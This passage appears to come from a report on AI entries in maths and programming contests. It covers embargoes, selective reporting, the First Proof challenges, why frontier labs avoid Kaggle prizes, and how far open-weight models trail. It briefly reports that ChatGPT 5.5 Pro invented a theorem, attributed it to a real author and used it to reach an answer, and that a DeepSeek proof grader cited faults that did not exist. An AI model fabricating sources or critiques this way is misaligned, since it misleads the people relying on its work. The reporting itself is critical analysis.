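| IMO 2025 | IMO coordinators, or markers the company chose | Disputed | No |
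| IMO 2026 | IMO organisers | None known | None known |
| IOI 2025 | Automatic judge | One week | None known |
| ICPC 2025 | Automatic judge | None known | None known |
| AtCoder heuristic final 2026 | Automatic judge | None known | In effect, as it is a public match |
| IOAI 2026 | Kaggle, with checks by the jury | Problems stay secret until IOAI releases them | Yes, but under a pseudonym if the entrant wishes |

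Many of the restrictions are meant to protect the students. The IOI adopted its one-week embargo soon after the complaints about early announcements at the 2025 IMO. Its scientific committee wanted the olympiad to proceed as usual for contestants and warned that AI entries would make extra work for the committees. IOAI planned to hand out its AI awards away from the main ceremony. Its rulebook also includes the aspiration that AI models "will never overshadow human capabilities, resilience and ingenuity".

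An embargo keeps attention on the students for a week, but it doesn't require a company to publish a bad score. Organisers may also find it awkward to demand that of a sponsor. OpenAI has sponsored the IMO Association, the IOI and AtCoder's finals. There is no sign that it asked for lenient terms, and a sponsor can't influence an automatic judge, but the organisers decide which results become public.

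### How a company can choose what to report

The simplest way for companies to make their results look better is to say nothing after a failure. Suppose five companies enter an olympiad, as at the 2025 IOI, and each has an independent 30% chance of a gold-medal score. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.7^5, or about 83%. If only the successful companies make announcements, readers will see a perfect record from systems that usually fail. The IOI's minutes don't name the five companies or give their scores, so readers depend on each company to report its own result.

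AtCoder avoided this by naming OpenAI in advance as the finalists' opponent, and it promised a live stream of the contest (atcoder_official, 2025, *AtCoder World Tour Finals 2025 Heuristic Announcement*).

IOAI did not allow entrants to withdraw after taking part, but they would see their percentiles and then have 48 hours to choose between appearing under their own name or a pseudonym. Entrants who chose a pseudonym could not win a medal. Readers could see how many systems had done badly, but not which companies had made the ones listed under pseudonyms. The rules don't make clear whether an organisation with three systems had to make the same choice for all of them. If not, it could put its name on the best one and use pseudonyms for the other two.

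A company can also raise its reported score without improving its system by running it several times and reporting only the best result. In the five reruns of NVIDIA's IOI system by Ficek and colleagues, the best score was 24 points above the average. A live judge makes this harder, but the IMO doesn't have one.

A cap on submissions limits only how many answers a company can submit for judging. Without a cap on computing power, the company can keep paying for more attempts until it gets a good score. The cost figures IOAI requested would at least have let readers compare a cheap success with an expensive one.

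Outsiders can test models after a contest even if the company doesn't volunteer a score, though they can't test internal models. Vals AI, for instance, reports that Gemini 4 Argon scored 100% on the 2026 IOI problems, which came out after Google had trained the model.

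## First Proof: labs answer a public mathematics challenge

On 5 February 2026, eleven mathematicians posted ten research questions online and gave anyone with an AI system about a week to answer them. Their project, First Proof, offers no prize money. Entrants could use any hardware and did not have to publish a model or its code, whereas Kaggle's rules on both keep closed models out. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both answered with unreleased systems, and each seems to have solved about half of the questions. For a second batch in June, the organisers ran the tests themselves, and OpenAI was the only large developer that took part.

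### Questions with hidden answers

In *First Proof*, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) posed ten questions, most of them taken from lemmas (smaller results that help prove a larger theorem) in their own current work. They had proved each one in about five pages or less but had not yet put the proofs online, so a model could not look them up. They posted encrypted answers and promised to reveal them on 13 February.

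This precaution mostly worked. In *First Proof is AI's toughest math test yet. The results are mixed*, Howlett (2026) reports that a nearly identical proof of problem 9 already existed, and that an archived web page contained a sketch of a proof for problem 1. The models the organisers tried still couldn't fill the gaps in the sketch.

Proofs like these need human markers, and few people are qualified to mark them. The organisers set no marking scheme and called the first batch an experiment, not a benchmark. They gave public models, including GPT-5.2 Pro, one attempt at the ten problems. The models produced confident-sounding proofs for all of them, but only the proofs for problems 9 and 10 were correct.

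*Aletheia tackles FirstProof autonomously* (Feng, Jung and colleagues, 2026) quotes the project's main rule, that an AI "should not rely on human input for any mathematical idea or content". People were also not supposed to help it find the core of a problem. The organisers hoped entrants would share complete transcripts, but had no way to check who had followed the rule.

### OpenAI's sprint

OpenAI posted its proofs at midnight on 14 February, just after the deadline. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said that six of the ten had a high chance of being correct. Mathematicians soon pointed to possible holes in at least one. Six days later, OpenAI withdrew its claim about problem 2 and stood by five proofs in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026). Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* also reports that five appeared correct in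 the end.

OpenAI was still training the model that week. When one version failed, staff sometimes suggested that a later version retry a strategy that had looked promising. After experts commented on some of the proofs, staff asked the model to expand or clarify parts of them. For some problems, staff posted the best of a few attempts, chosen by human judgment. OpenAI admitted that its process "was not as clean as we would like".

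Suggesting which strategy to retry is the clearest breach of the rule. The model may have come up with the strategy, but a person judged it worth pursuing, and that judgment is a large part of mathematical research.

The requests for clarification are harder to classify. Feng and colleagues, who work mostly at Google, thought such an exchange might still count as autonomous if the full transcript was public and observers agreed that people had added no mathematics. OpenAI published only examples meant to simulate its exchanges, so outsiders can't check whether people added any. Feng and colleagues did not think the rules forbade choosing the best attempt, but they warned that it could give a huge advantage that had little to do with the AI's ability.

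OpenAI posted an attempt at every problem, so readers could see which attempts had failed, but not how many others the company had discarded.

### Google's answer

Google DeepMind ran two versions of Aletheia, a mathematics agent powered by Gemini 3 Deep Think. Staff pasted in the questions unchanged and did not intervene while the agents worked. Google emailed the proofs to the organisers 52 minutes before the deadline.

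Together, the two versions solved six problems, according to most of the experts Google consulted. Two of the seven experts who read the proof of problem 8 considered it incomplete. One version solved four problems, and the other solved five if problem 8 counts. Reaching six therefore required people to choose the better proof for each problem, although they did not help write the proofs. Neither version returned an answer for the other four problems, which spared the experts from checking bad proofs.

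OpenAI and Google together solved eight problems, all except 1 and 3. Scientific American reports that public models solved only three, even after outside groups spent the week building software to make several models check one another. Better internal models, better software around them or undisclosed human help could all explain the difference.

OpenAI's account makes it hard to separate these explanations. James Lee, a researcher at the company, recalled that its model first solved problems 9 and 10, the same two that public models had solved for the organisers. The other three followed as training progressed, but by then staff were also giving the model hints. Human hints are less likely to explain Google's result, but Aletheia did use a great deal of computing power. On problem 7, it used about ten times as much as Google had seen it need before.

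### The organisers take over

After the first batch, Mohammed Abouzaid of Stanford, one of the organisers, said they would have to run any non-public model themselves, because otherwise "it's not clear what we're testing". They eventually excluded internal models altogether, and Moskowitz reports in *First Proof's second batch of math problems test AI* that they turned down offers to test them. Lauren Williams of Harvard, another organiser, said a public service for mathematicians needed to test models that mathematicians could use.

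*First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) sets out the new conditions. Each system had to call public models over the internet, take in all ten problems at once and finish within 24 hours without further input. Entrants had to let First Proof publish their code, logs and answers, but the models could stay closed. The organisers ran every system on their own cloud account, much as the AIMO organisers had tested o3-preview themselves.

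This test was easy for OpenAI to enter. The company supplied a one-page prompt for ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, a model it already sold. Three academic teams entered harnesses that called commercial models many times and checked the results.

Thirty mathematicians marked the proofs, spending two days together at Harvard. They knew the systems only by random animal names, such as Ocelot and Badger. Two or three experts read each proof and rated it as essentially flawless, needing minor revisions, needing major revisions, or a reject. Proofs passed if they were rated essentially flawless or needing only minor revisions. Referees were to treat an error as minor if a competent specialist could fix it without anyone needing to check the correction.

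| System | Main model | Passes out of 10 | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil (ETH Zurich and Aarhus) | GPT-5.5 Pro | 6 | $3,186 |
| UCLA Moonshot Harness | GPT-5.5 Pro | 5 | $4,799 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro alone | GPT-5.5 Pro | 5 | $117 |
| Momus (Princeton) | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | $1,014 |

*AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* (Howlett, 2026) gives the best score as six or seven, because some proofs were on the border between minor and major revisions. Errors on OpenAI's servers stopped ProofCouncil from answering problem 6, which ChatGPT 5.5 Pro solved on its own. The organisers thought ProofCouncil would plausibly have solved it too.

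ProofCouncil passed one more problem than its main model did alone, at 27 times the cost. The UCLA harness cost even more and produced no net gain. Momus's score is weak evidence of Gemini's ability because a technical fault corrupted part of Momus's run.

### What a pass meant

In Problem 3, for example, several coins each land heads with probability p and have weights that add up to 1. The task is to find the values of p for which, whatever the weights, there is a probability of at least p that the coins landing heads weigh at least p in total.

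It isn't true for p = 0.4. With three coins of equal weight, one head contributes a third of the total weight, so at least two must land heads. This happens with probability 3 × 0.4² × 0.6 + 0.4³ = 0.352, which is less than 0.4.

The mathematicians who set the problem suspected that the statement might hold for every p up to 1/3. They had proved it only for values up to 10⁻⁴⁶, by connecting it to a conjecture from the 1980s. ProofCouncil missed that connection but proved the statement for some other values, such as 1/3, 1/4 and 1/5, and for another family that the referees thought was new. Its answer passed, although neither the mathematicians nor the AI had fully solved the problem.

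Other passing proofs relied heavily on published work. Three systems solved problem 2 by adapting a paper by Richard Schwartz, who had set the problem. Two of them copied even the paper's labels without citing it. The organisers noted that a journal would probably have rejected such a submission for plagiarism, but they didn't fail correct proofs over citations.

The failures could be hard to spot. On problem 4, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro invented a theorem that was essentially the statement it had to prove, attributed it to an earlier paper by the problem's author, and easily deduced the answer from it.

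*Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test* (Castelvecchi, 2026) compares these scores with the abilities of top mathematicians. But the organisers accepted only problems that somebody had already solved, so people were bound to score ten out of ten. Nobody gave other mathematicians the same ten problems and 24 hours to solve them.

The time a problem had taken its authors was also a poor predictor of how difficult it would be for AI. Problem 6 came out of four or five months of serious work by two mathematicians, and ChatGPT 5.5 Pro produced an essentially flawless proof for $11. Larry Guth had spent about two weeks, part-time, on problem 4, but no system made substantial progress on it. Williams thought the unsolved problems tended to be further from the published literature.

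### February and June compared

| | First batch, February | Second batch, June |
|---|---|---|
| Models allowed | Any | Public only |
| Who ran them | Entrants | Organisers |
| Time | About a week | 24 hours |
| Human help | Against the rules, but unchecked | Almost certainly none |
| Marking | Informal online discussion | Two or three experts per proof |
| Large developers taking part | OpenAI, Google DeepMind | OpenAI |
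| Best single system | 6, by Google's count | 6 |

AI had progressed between February and June, even though both scores were six. The February score required an internal system and human selection between two proofs, while a university team matched it in June using models that anyone could pay for. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro solved as many problems in a few hours without help as OpenAI's internal model had in a week with hints.

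The June problems were probably harder, too. Their solutions could run to eight pages, and several public models had solved none of them in 30-minute trials beforehand. Public models had solved two of the ten February problems.

The tighter procedure made clear who had done the work, but not why there was a gap between public and internal systems in February. Finding out would have required running an internal model under the same conditions. Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge mathematician who runs his own AI tests, told Castelvecchi he would have liked to see that done for all three leading labs, "just to see where the actual frontier currently is".

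Neither Google DeepMind nor Anthropic entered in June. Castelvecchi notes that the rule on public models excluded Aletheia and the full version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos. The rule still allowed both companies to enter models they already sold. The academic teams used both companies' models in their harnesses, and Anthropic gave money to First Proof.

*Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026) calls First Proof an independent assessment. That seems fair even though OpenAI was among the donors, because the donations came without conditions and none of the money went to the editors who decided the results.

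### How quickly the scores aged

Anthropic joined for the third batch in October, and the organisers again ran every system. Google did not enter. According to First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026), Anthropic's entry, Siege, ran on Claude Opus 5.5. By then ProofCouncil was also using Claude Fable 5.1, so Anthropic was selling at least one strong model that it had not entered.

*Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) gives Siege's score as three. Wrong answers could now lose points, and Siege declined to answer five of the ten problems. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved seven for $36, and ProofCouncil, which used Astra among other models, solved nine for $1,888. First Proof reports that every problem was solved by at least one system.

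By then AI was also solving problems that no person had solved. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) describes OpenAI's release that month of 372 results on open problems. OpenAI said that 63% of them were full solutions and that it had tried about 4,000 problems. In November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) reports that he found the proof with Claude. The Lean community certified the proof the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The June score of six out of ten is therefore badly out of date as a measure of what AI can prove.

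First Proof still lets readers count failures as well as successes, which most announcements of solved problems do not. Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, cite Terence Tao's complaint that companies announce successes but not failures, and often leave out the cost and the amount of human guidance. Their own test gave five AI systems the same 68 open problems and $300 for each. GPT-6 Astra solved 3% of them and the others solved none.

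## Why frontier developers stay out, and what brings them in

In June 2026, First Proof let developers enter closed models without opening them, but OpenAI was the only large developer that took part. Google DeepMind and Anthropic could have entered models they already sold, but didn't. Contest rules therefore can't be the only reason frontier developers stay away, although Kaggle's rules are enough to keep out their best models.

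No frontier developer appears to have publicly explained why it doesn't enter the Kaggle prizes. The closest is OpenAI's statement on why it declined the IMO's invitation to a Lean contest in 2025. Otherwise, outsiders have to infer the companies' reasons from the companies' actions.

### What the rules forbid

ARC Prize's rules allow companies that make closed models to enter, but not with those models. To win with its best model, a developer would have to give it to Kaggle and then publish it.

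Price has become less of an obstacle. The *ARC Prize 2025* competition page set a target of about $2.50 a task for the Grand Prize. By December 2025, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 both cost less than that per task, although neither scored close to the required 85%.

Publishing its methods might also harm a developer's business considerably. In Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*, a podcast interview recorded soon after the 2025 IMO, Noam Brown said that OpenAI's system had used several agents in parallel, but that the team probably couldn't go into much detail about how. He also said that OpenAI had used the same general techniques in other systems or planned to. Publishing them to win an ARC Prize would show competitors how OpenAI builds its products.

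The rules explain why GPT-6 Astra wasn't in the contest, but not why OpenAI stayed out. A developer could enter with an open-weight model such as OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B or Google's Gemma, as contestants have. OpenAI could presumably have run GPT-OSS on Codex, the agent software that Frieder used, and published the result without revealing anything about Astra.

### Prize money and researchers' time

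The 2026 ARC Prize offered about $2 million across its three tracks. TNW's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026) reports that OpenAI took in $10 billion in the third quarter of that year, which is about $2 million every 26 minutes.

No entrant can expect to win the whole pool, either. Faisal reports that ARC Prize awarded nearly $1 million in 2026 and that Yi-Chia Chen received about $450,000 of it. In 2025, when nobody won the Grand Prize, the prize for the highest score was $25,000 and the prize for the best paper was $50,000.

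Researchers' time can easily cost more than that. Alexander Wei told Sequoia Capital that OpenAI's IMO attempt had a core team of three people and that the final push lasted a couple of months. That is about half a year of one person's work. If each researcher cost the company $1 million a year, which is only a guess, the final push cost about $500,000, or 20 times the 2025 first prize for the highest score. This excludes computing power and the work of the teams who trained the underlying models.

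Entering a contest also takes those researchers away from other work. Brown, who had spent years on AI systems for poker and the board game Diplomacy, said that with AI improving so fast, building a system that could do only one task no longer seemed the best use of time. His comment is the most direct evidence of why a frontier developer might avoid a specialised contest. His reasoning fits the 2025 ARC Prize well, since NVARC won with a small model trained on artificial puzzles, but it fits 2026 less well because Frieder's entry used a general coding agent.

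Developers spend money on contests that pay them nothing, so money can't be the whole reason they stay out of prize competitions. OpenAI's larger o3-preview run on the ARC puzzles would have cost $456,000 at later retail prices, and the company has also sponsored olympiads and AtCoder's finals. The prize matters much less to OpenAI than what it would have to publish to win. If it released its best model, other companies could sell access to it the next day, so doubling the prize would hardly change OpenAI's decision.

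### Public losses and private runs

A company that enters a contest openly may lose in public, but if it runs its model privately on the same problems, it can keep a bad score to itself.

A developer can test its model privately only if it has the problems. IMO problems become public after each exam, and OpenAI's team started its model on them at about one in the morning, without needing permission. Kaggle keeps some problems hidden, so to try those a developer has to enter the contest or ask the organisers for a test.

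A simple model shows when official entry is worthwhile. Suppose a company has a probability p of reaching gold. If it succeeds, people find an official result more credible than a self-announced one, and that extra credibility has value C to the company. If it fails officially, the embarrassment does harm L, while a private failure does no harm because nobody hears about it. Official entry is then the better choice only if pC is greater than (1 − p)L. This means C must be more than 2L when p = 1/3, but only more than L/9 when p = 0.9.

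About two months before the 2025 IMO, OpenAI's own researchers disagreed about their chance of winning gold. Brown recalled that a colleague put it below one in three, while Brown was willing to bet on gold. The IMO's invitation arrived around the same time, so accepting it would have been a gamble. But Brown said the team declined because Lean was too limited for the general reasoning they were working on. Wei added that people can reason informally about much more of the world than they can translate into formal statements.

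The extra credibility of official marking may not have been worth much either. The Express Tribune's *Google, OpenAI earn gold at high school maths contest* (2025), based on a Reuters report, credits both companies equally in its headline, although IMO coordinators had marked only Google's proofs. A company that expects such coverage has little reason to risk an official failure.

There is also good evidence that fear of losing isn't the main reason developers stay out. The Decoder reports that after OpenAI's system lost to Psyho at AtCoder's 2025 final, OpenAI researcher Jerry Tworek listed this "close loss to a human" among the week's major announcements, alongside the IMO result. OpenAI competed again the next year. In First Proof's June 2026 test, OpenAI's entry solved fewer problems than a university team's, and Anthropic's entry in October solved only three.

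A respectable loss can be good publicity. Second place among the world's best programmers was an impressive result for an AI system in 2025. A frontier developer would have found it harder to publicize finishing second on Kaggle to a student whose program ran on the same small machine. Fear of losing may therefore keep developers out of only some contests, but this is a guess.

Official marking may matter more to companies with less of a reputation in AI. After the 2026 IMO, Xiaohongshu pointed out that no language model had previously earned a perfect score "under the IMO's official judging process", according to The Standard's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest*. People might have doubted a perfect score if the social media company had marked its own model's answers. OpenAI and Anthropic needed official marking less because they sold models that outsiders could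 test on the same problems.

### Control over the announcement

A company that runs its own test decides when to publish and what to compare the result with. In 2025 OpenAI announced its IMO score two days before Google, which was waiting for permission to announce its own.

Waiting also let Google DeepMind (2025) describe itself as part of the "inaugural cohort" whose results the IMO had officially graded and certified. Demis Hassabis called it "the first official gold-level performance grading for an AI system", in remarks that Willison quotes. OpenAI got headlines earlier but couldn't claim the IMO's endorsement.

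Some people at the companies thought waiting to announce results was good manners. In *openai claiming gold medal results* (Jiang, 2025), a forum thread, former Google DeepMind researcher Oliver Nash recalled that the company's 2024 team had promised to share nothing until the competition ended. He wrote that the IMO is an event for children and that companies should let people celebrate them "before advertising corporate interests".

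Daniel Spielman, a Yale professor who helped set the First Proof problems, told Scientific American that employees of AI companies write almost all the papers about people using language models. He said this "comes across as a bit of an advertisement". The more readers discount such papers, the more a company that expects to do well gains from an independent test.

It is hard to tell how much developers' control over announcements matters by itself. Developers accept ARC Prize's testing policy, which gives sponsors no say over results, although a developer can decide when an unreleased model's score is published by choosing the model's release date. Makers of verified systems may also display ARC Prize's badge beside their scores on social media, on websites and in papers.

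### What the organisers want

Some prizes exist to support open research, so the absence of closed models is partly intended. ARC Prize lists "Open source progress towards AGI" (artificial general intelligence) as one of its contest's three goals. It says its main mission is to speed up progress by "making cutting-edge solutions freely available to the entire research community". Anyone may use its public data, but it calls official participation a "privilege" that comes with a commitment to openness.

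XTX Markets says it created the AIMO Prize in 2023 "to spur the open development of AI models that can reason mathematically". The grand prize is for a publicly shared model, so a closed model would not advance that goal however well it scored at olympiads.

The rules on openness have become stricter. ARC Prize now makes teams publish before they learn their final score. AIMO Prize limited a 2026 contest to fully open models, which excludes even GPT-OSS and Gemma, so neither OpenAI nor Google could enter it with any of its own models.

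Both organisers have tested closed models and want to know how well they do, but they want the prize money to go to people who publish. This explains the rules, but not why a company with a suitable open model doesn't enter, since the organisers would presumably be delighted to have it.

### A large company that does enter

Size and wealth don't keep a company from entering prize competitions. NVIDIA staff won the second AIMO progress prize and the 2025 ARC Prize, and they directed the AIMO prize money to the company's charitable foundation.

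NVIDIA's team gave the company's blog several reasons for taking part in the AIMO contest. Igor Gitman said the team would have been working on mathematical reasoning anyway, and that Kaggle let it check how well its models performed on problems set by others. Christof Henkel said that lessons from the contest went into NVIDIA's open-source software. The company also used data and techniques from the winning entry to train Llama Nemotron Ultra, which it released soon afterwards. Henkel regained first place among Kaggle's more than 23 million users, and such recognition probably helps NVIDIA recruit.

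The most likely reason NVIDIA can be open is that it makes most of its money from chips, and free software that runs well on those chips gives people a reason to buy more of them. OpenAI and Anthropic sell access to models, so giving one away would compete with their own product. This explanation fits the pattern, but no one at these companies appears to have described the decision this way.

NVIDIA has also published more than any contest required. After submitting a system to the 2026 IMO, Moshkov and colleagues released their models, data and code, and a new set of 200 olympiad-level problems. They also reported how much computing time and how many tokens the system used. A company that charges by the token for a closed model might not want to reveal how many tokens its best results take.

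### Supplying contestants with models

When contestants build on an open-weight model such as GPT-OSS, its developer gets publicity at almost no risk. People will probably blame the contestant if a program built on GPT-OSS does badly, while contestants whose programs do well often write about them. In *Solving International Mathematical Olympiad with GPT-OSS-120B (AIMO3)*, the contestant cyberzzhhss reports solving all ten problems on an IMO-style test. The paper is free publicity for OpenAI, though ten problems are too few to show much about the model's ability.

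DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, formally gave closed models a similar role in its AI Cyber Challenge, a two-year contest to build programs that find and repair flaws in open-source software. In August 2024 DARPA (2024) named seven finalists and awarded each $2 million. Team Atlanta, a group from Georgia Tech, Samsung Research and two South Korean universities, won the first prize of $4 million in the final a year later, according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). Trail of Bits, a small security company from New York, won $3 million, and Theori won $1.5 million.

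Anthropic, Google and OpenAI didn't compete. Each gave technical support and $350,000 in model credits for the final, or $50,000 per team. They had also given smaller amounts of credit for the semifinal.

The developers provided $1.05 million in credits for the final, less than a twentieth of the $22.5 million in prize money for the seven semifinal awards and three final prizes. The credits probably cost the developers less than $1.05 million, since they are valued at the price customers pay and not at what it costs to run the model.

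Trail of Bits (2025) reports that the two highest-placed teams spent the most on model queries, and that Theori, in third place, spent about half as much. With so few teams, this is weak evidence that spending more led to a higher place. Trail of Bits attributed its second place largely to the accuracy of its submissions.

DARPA required all seven finalists to release their systems as open-source software, but the closed models those systems used remained closed. An organiser can therefore require entrants to publish their own work without asking a model's developer to publish anything. ARC Prize goes further and requires an open-source licence for borrowed components too.

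DARPA could also worry less about leaks because it planned to publish the challenges after the final, whereas ARC Prize has to keep its private tasks secret to reuse them. The companies that ran the models also weren't competing for the prizes, so they had little reason to misuse what they saw.

The arrangement has drawbacks. Anyone can download the winning software, but running it as the winners did requires paying for closed models, which their developers may later withdraw. It is also hard to tell from the final ranking which developer had the best model, because every team had credits from all three companies and built its own software around the models. For the same reason, none of the three companies could clearly lose to the others.

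### Sponsorship

Developers can also get publicity from a contest by sponsoring it, whether or not they enter. When OpenAI gave ChatGPT Pro subscriptions to the gold medallists at the 2026 olympiad, the IMO's announcement began by quoting the company's mission statement.

A developer can sponsor a competition and still compete in it, as OpenAI did at AtCoder's 2025 final and the 2025 IOI. Sponsoring may make it easier to enter because the developer already knows the organisers, and the organisers may be more willing to make room for a sponsor, as the IOI's sponsorship talks suggest.

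### Which arrangements drew closed models in

Frontier developers have responded very differently to the various arrangements:

| Arrangement | Examples | What the developer gives up | Frontier developers known to have taken part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prize contest | ARC Prize and AIMO on Kaggle | Model weights and methods | None as entrants |
| Separate leaderboard | ARC Prize Verified | Control over the test | OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, xAI |
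| One-off test by organisers | AIMO's test of o3-preview; First Proof, June and October 2026 | Control over the test | OpenAI, and Anthropic in October |
| AI entry at a human contest, 2025 | IMO, IOI, ICPC, AtCoder | Some control over timing | Google at the IMO and ICPC; OpenAI at the IOI, ICPC and AtCoder |
| AI entry at a human contest, 2026 | IMO, IOAI, AtCoder | Some control over timing | OpenAI at AtCoder |
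| Supplying models to contestants | DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge | Credits and staff time | Anthropic, Google, OpenAI |

Every arrangement that attracted frontier developers let them keep their models on their own servers. This is strong evidence that the Kaggle rules matter. But the 2026 olympiads also allowed this, and frontier developers don't seem to have entered.

Separate leaderboards have attracted the most developers, partly because they require so little. ARC Prize's staff do the testing, so a developer doesn't have to build anything, assign a team or necessarily pay, although ARC Prize accepts donated credits from labs. Appearing on the leaderboard may therefore mean only that a company didn't refuse. Companies that report ARC scores alongside their own models have made a more deliberate choice.

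Tests run by organisers have worked when they were similarly easy to enter. OpenAI needed only a one-page prompt to enter First Proof in June. It had written in February, after its untidy first attempt, that it hoped to discuss a more rigorous test with the organisers, so it doesn't seem to have been trying to avoid scrutiny.

Human contests gave developers a reason to show internal models publicly in 2025, when a gold medal was still news. That reason was weaker a year later, because customers could already buy a model that scored 42 on the IMO and would have learned little from an official 42. Wei had anticipated this in his interview with Sequoia Capital, where he said the frontier had moved from short competition problems to ones that take much longer to solve.

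The 2026 IOAI track required more of entrants. According to IOAI (2026), organisations had to register between 1 June and 15 July, weeks before the first problems appeared, so they had to commit before seeing how their systems did. The best systems would receive official medals and an invitation to speak at a symposium. The stricter terms might have put frontier developers off, or the developers might have had little interest in another student olympiad. It is impossible to tell because there is no published list of entrants.

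AtCoder's 2026 final also had demanding terms, but OpenAI still entered. It had to compete live, on a date it hadn't chosen, against people who had beaten it the year before. No AI system had ever won that final, so OpenAI had something to prove there, which was no longer true of the IMO.

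## How far open-weight contest entries trail the frontier

Frontier developers keep their best models out of the Kaggle prizes, so entrants build on models that anyone can download. In the first half of 2026, the best of those models trailed the best closed ones by roughly four to seven months on a broad set of benchmarks. A contest entry can be further behind because its team must also fit the model onto the contest machine, though it can be ahead on one narrow kind of puzzle.

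### From a closed model to a contest entry

The lag at a given score is the time between when a closed system first reaches it and when a contest-legal entry first does so on comparable problems. If a closed system passes 80% in January and a contest entry passes it in September, the lag is eight months. Usually an open-weight model with enough hardware reaches the score during that gap, and a team then adapts the model to the contest's limits.

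Open-weight models can come close to a frontier model's scores within months. OpenAI released o3 on 16 April 2025 and the open-weight GPT-OSS-120B on 5 August. On that year's AIME, an American school competition with whole-number answers, OpenAI reports 98.4% for o3 and 97.9% for GPT-OSS-120B when both could use tools. By 1 December, less than four months after GPT-OSS-120B's release, the leading entry in AIMO's third round had reached 38 out of 50 with open models.

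Open-weight models can be slow to catch up with the frontier because a closed developer may keep a new model private for months, and because open-weight developers tend to have less computing power. Epoch AI roughly estimates that training GPT-5 took about eleven times as much compute as training Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model that came out almost six months later and scored slightly lower.

Teams then need time to fine-tune and compress a model, and they must leave memory free for its reasoning. Nitarach's eight simultaneous attempts at a problem had to share the roughly 5 gigabytes that GPT-OSS-120B left free. But Nitarach did no extra training, so preparing a model can take little time when it already nearly fits in the machine's memory.

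A contest's calendar and rules add to the delay. Teams can't post scores until the contest opens, and the organiser may admit only models released before a cutoff date. A cutoff gives every team the same choice of models and excludes any model trained after the problems might have leaked, but it also means the results reflect older models. *ARC Prize 2025* ran from 26 March to 3 November. A cutoff on the opening day would have excluded GPT-OSS-120B, and every final entry would have used models that were at least seven months old by the close.

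### Estimates for models in general

Epoch AI combines each model's scores on many benchmarks into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In May 2026 it reported that open-weight models had trailed closed ones by an average of four months since January. The average gap on this index was 8 points, with a 90% confidence interval of 7 to 11.

To measure the lag in months, Epoch took the best open-weight model available on each day and found the most recent date on which the best closed model was not clearly better. To account for uncertainty, it resampled the benchmark scores and recalculated the index each time. Epoch counted the open-weight model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the resamples. This is a generous test, and the lag rose to six months when Epoch required the open-weight model's best estimate to be higher.

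The 8-point gap also supports the longer figure. The best score on the index has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, according to Epoch AI's analysis. At that rate, an 8-point gain takes about seven months, with a confidence interval of six to just over nine months.

Kimi K2.6, a typical case, came out on 20 April 2026 with an index of 151.6, below the 153.5 of Gemini 3 Pro, which was released five months earlier. The lag then grew by one day each day until a better open-weight model came out.

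Epoch gives two reasons why its estimates of the gap may be too low. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks than on public ones, perhaps because their developers tune them harder to the public ones. The index also leaves out closed models that only their developers can test.

In October 2025, Epoch AI put the average lag at three months and the gap at about 7 points. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports a slight widening since then, but the evidence for a trend is weak because the earlier average covers almost three years and the later one only five months. Epoch's 2024 estimate of about a year, with a range of 5 to 22 months, is now outdated.

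The lag varies with the task. In tests of finding and exploiting security flaws, AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, found that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released in June 2026, did about as well as a closed model from four months earlier on narrow tasks and one from seven months earlier on longer exercises. CAISI, AISI's American counterpart, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model for cybersecurity at its release but still significantly weaker than the strongest closed US models. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists later results for cybersecurity and for a visual test about assembling furniture.

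| Published | What the estimate covers | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | General index, 2023 to 2025 | 3 months |
| May 2026 | General index, January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 under the stricter test |
| July 2026 | Cybersecurity (AISI) | 4 to 7 months |
| September 2026 | Furniture assembly | About 7 months |
| October 2026 | Cybersecurity (Epoch AI) | 6 to 7 months |

How far GPT-OSS-120B trailed the frontier depends heavily on the test. It came out less than four months after o3 and almost equalled it on the AIME. But Epoch's general index puts it more than six points below o3, at about the level of o1 from December 2024, which means it was nearly eight months behind at release. Its index score is unusually uncertain, with an interval of 135 to 148, so the true lag could be much shorter.

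All these estimates describe past gaps, since a gap can be timed only after it has closed. yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, calculates that GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.4 after 3.4 months, with a score of 51 on an index run by the testing company Artificial Analysis. Claude Fable 5 had already scored 60, and nobody could yet know how long open-weight models would take to gain the other nine points.

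### IMO gold with downloadable weights

OpenAI and Google announced their gold-medal scores in July 2025. In November, *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo et al., 2025) reported that an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek had solved the same five problems, also for 35 points. That makes the lag about four months, but the comparison somewhat favors DeepSeek because the problems had been public since July and experts working with the company marked the proofs.

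DeepSeek first trained a model to grade proofs, using scores that mathematicians had given to sample proofs. This grader could give a bad proof the right score while citing faults that didn't exist, so DeepSeek trained a second model to check whether the cited faults were real. It then used the grader's scores as the reward for training a model to write proofs and assess its own work honestly.

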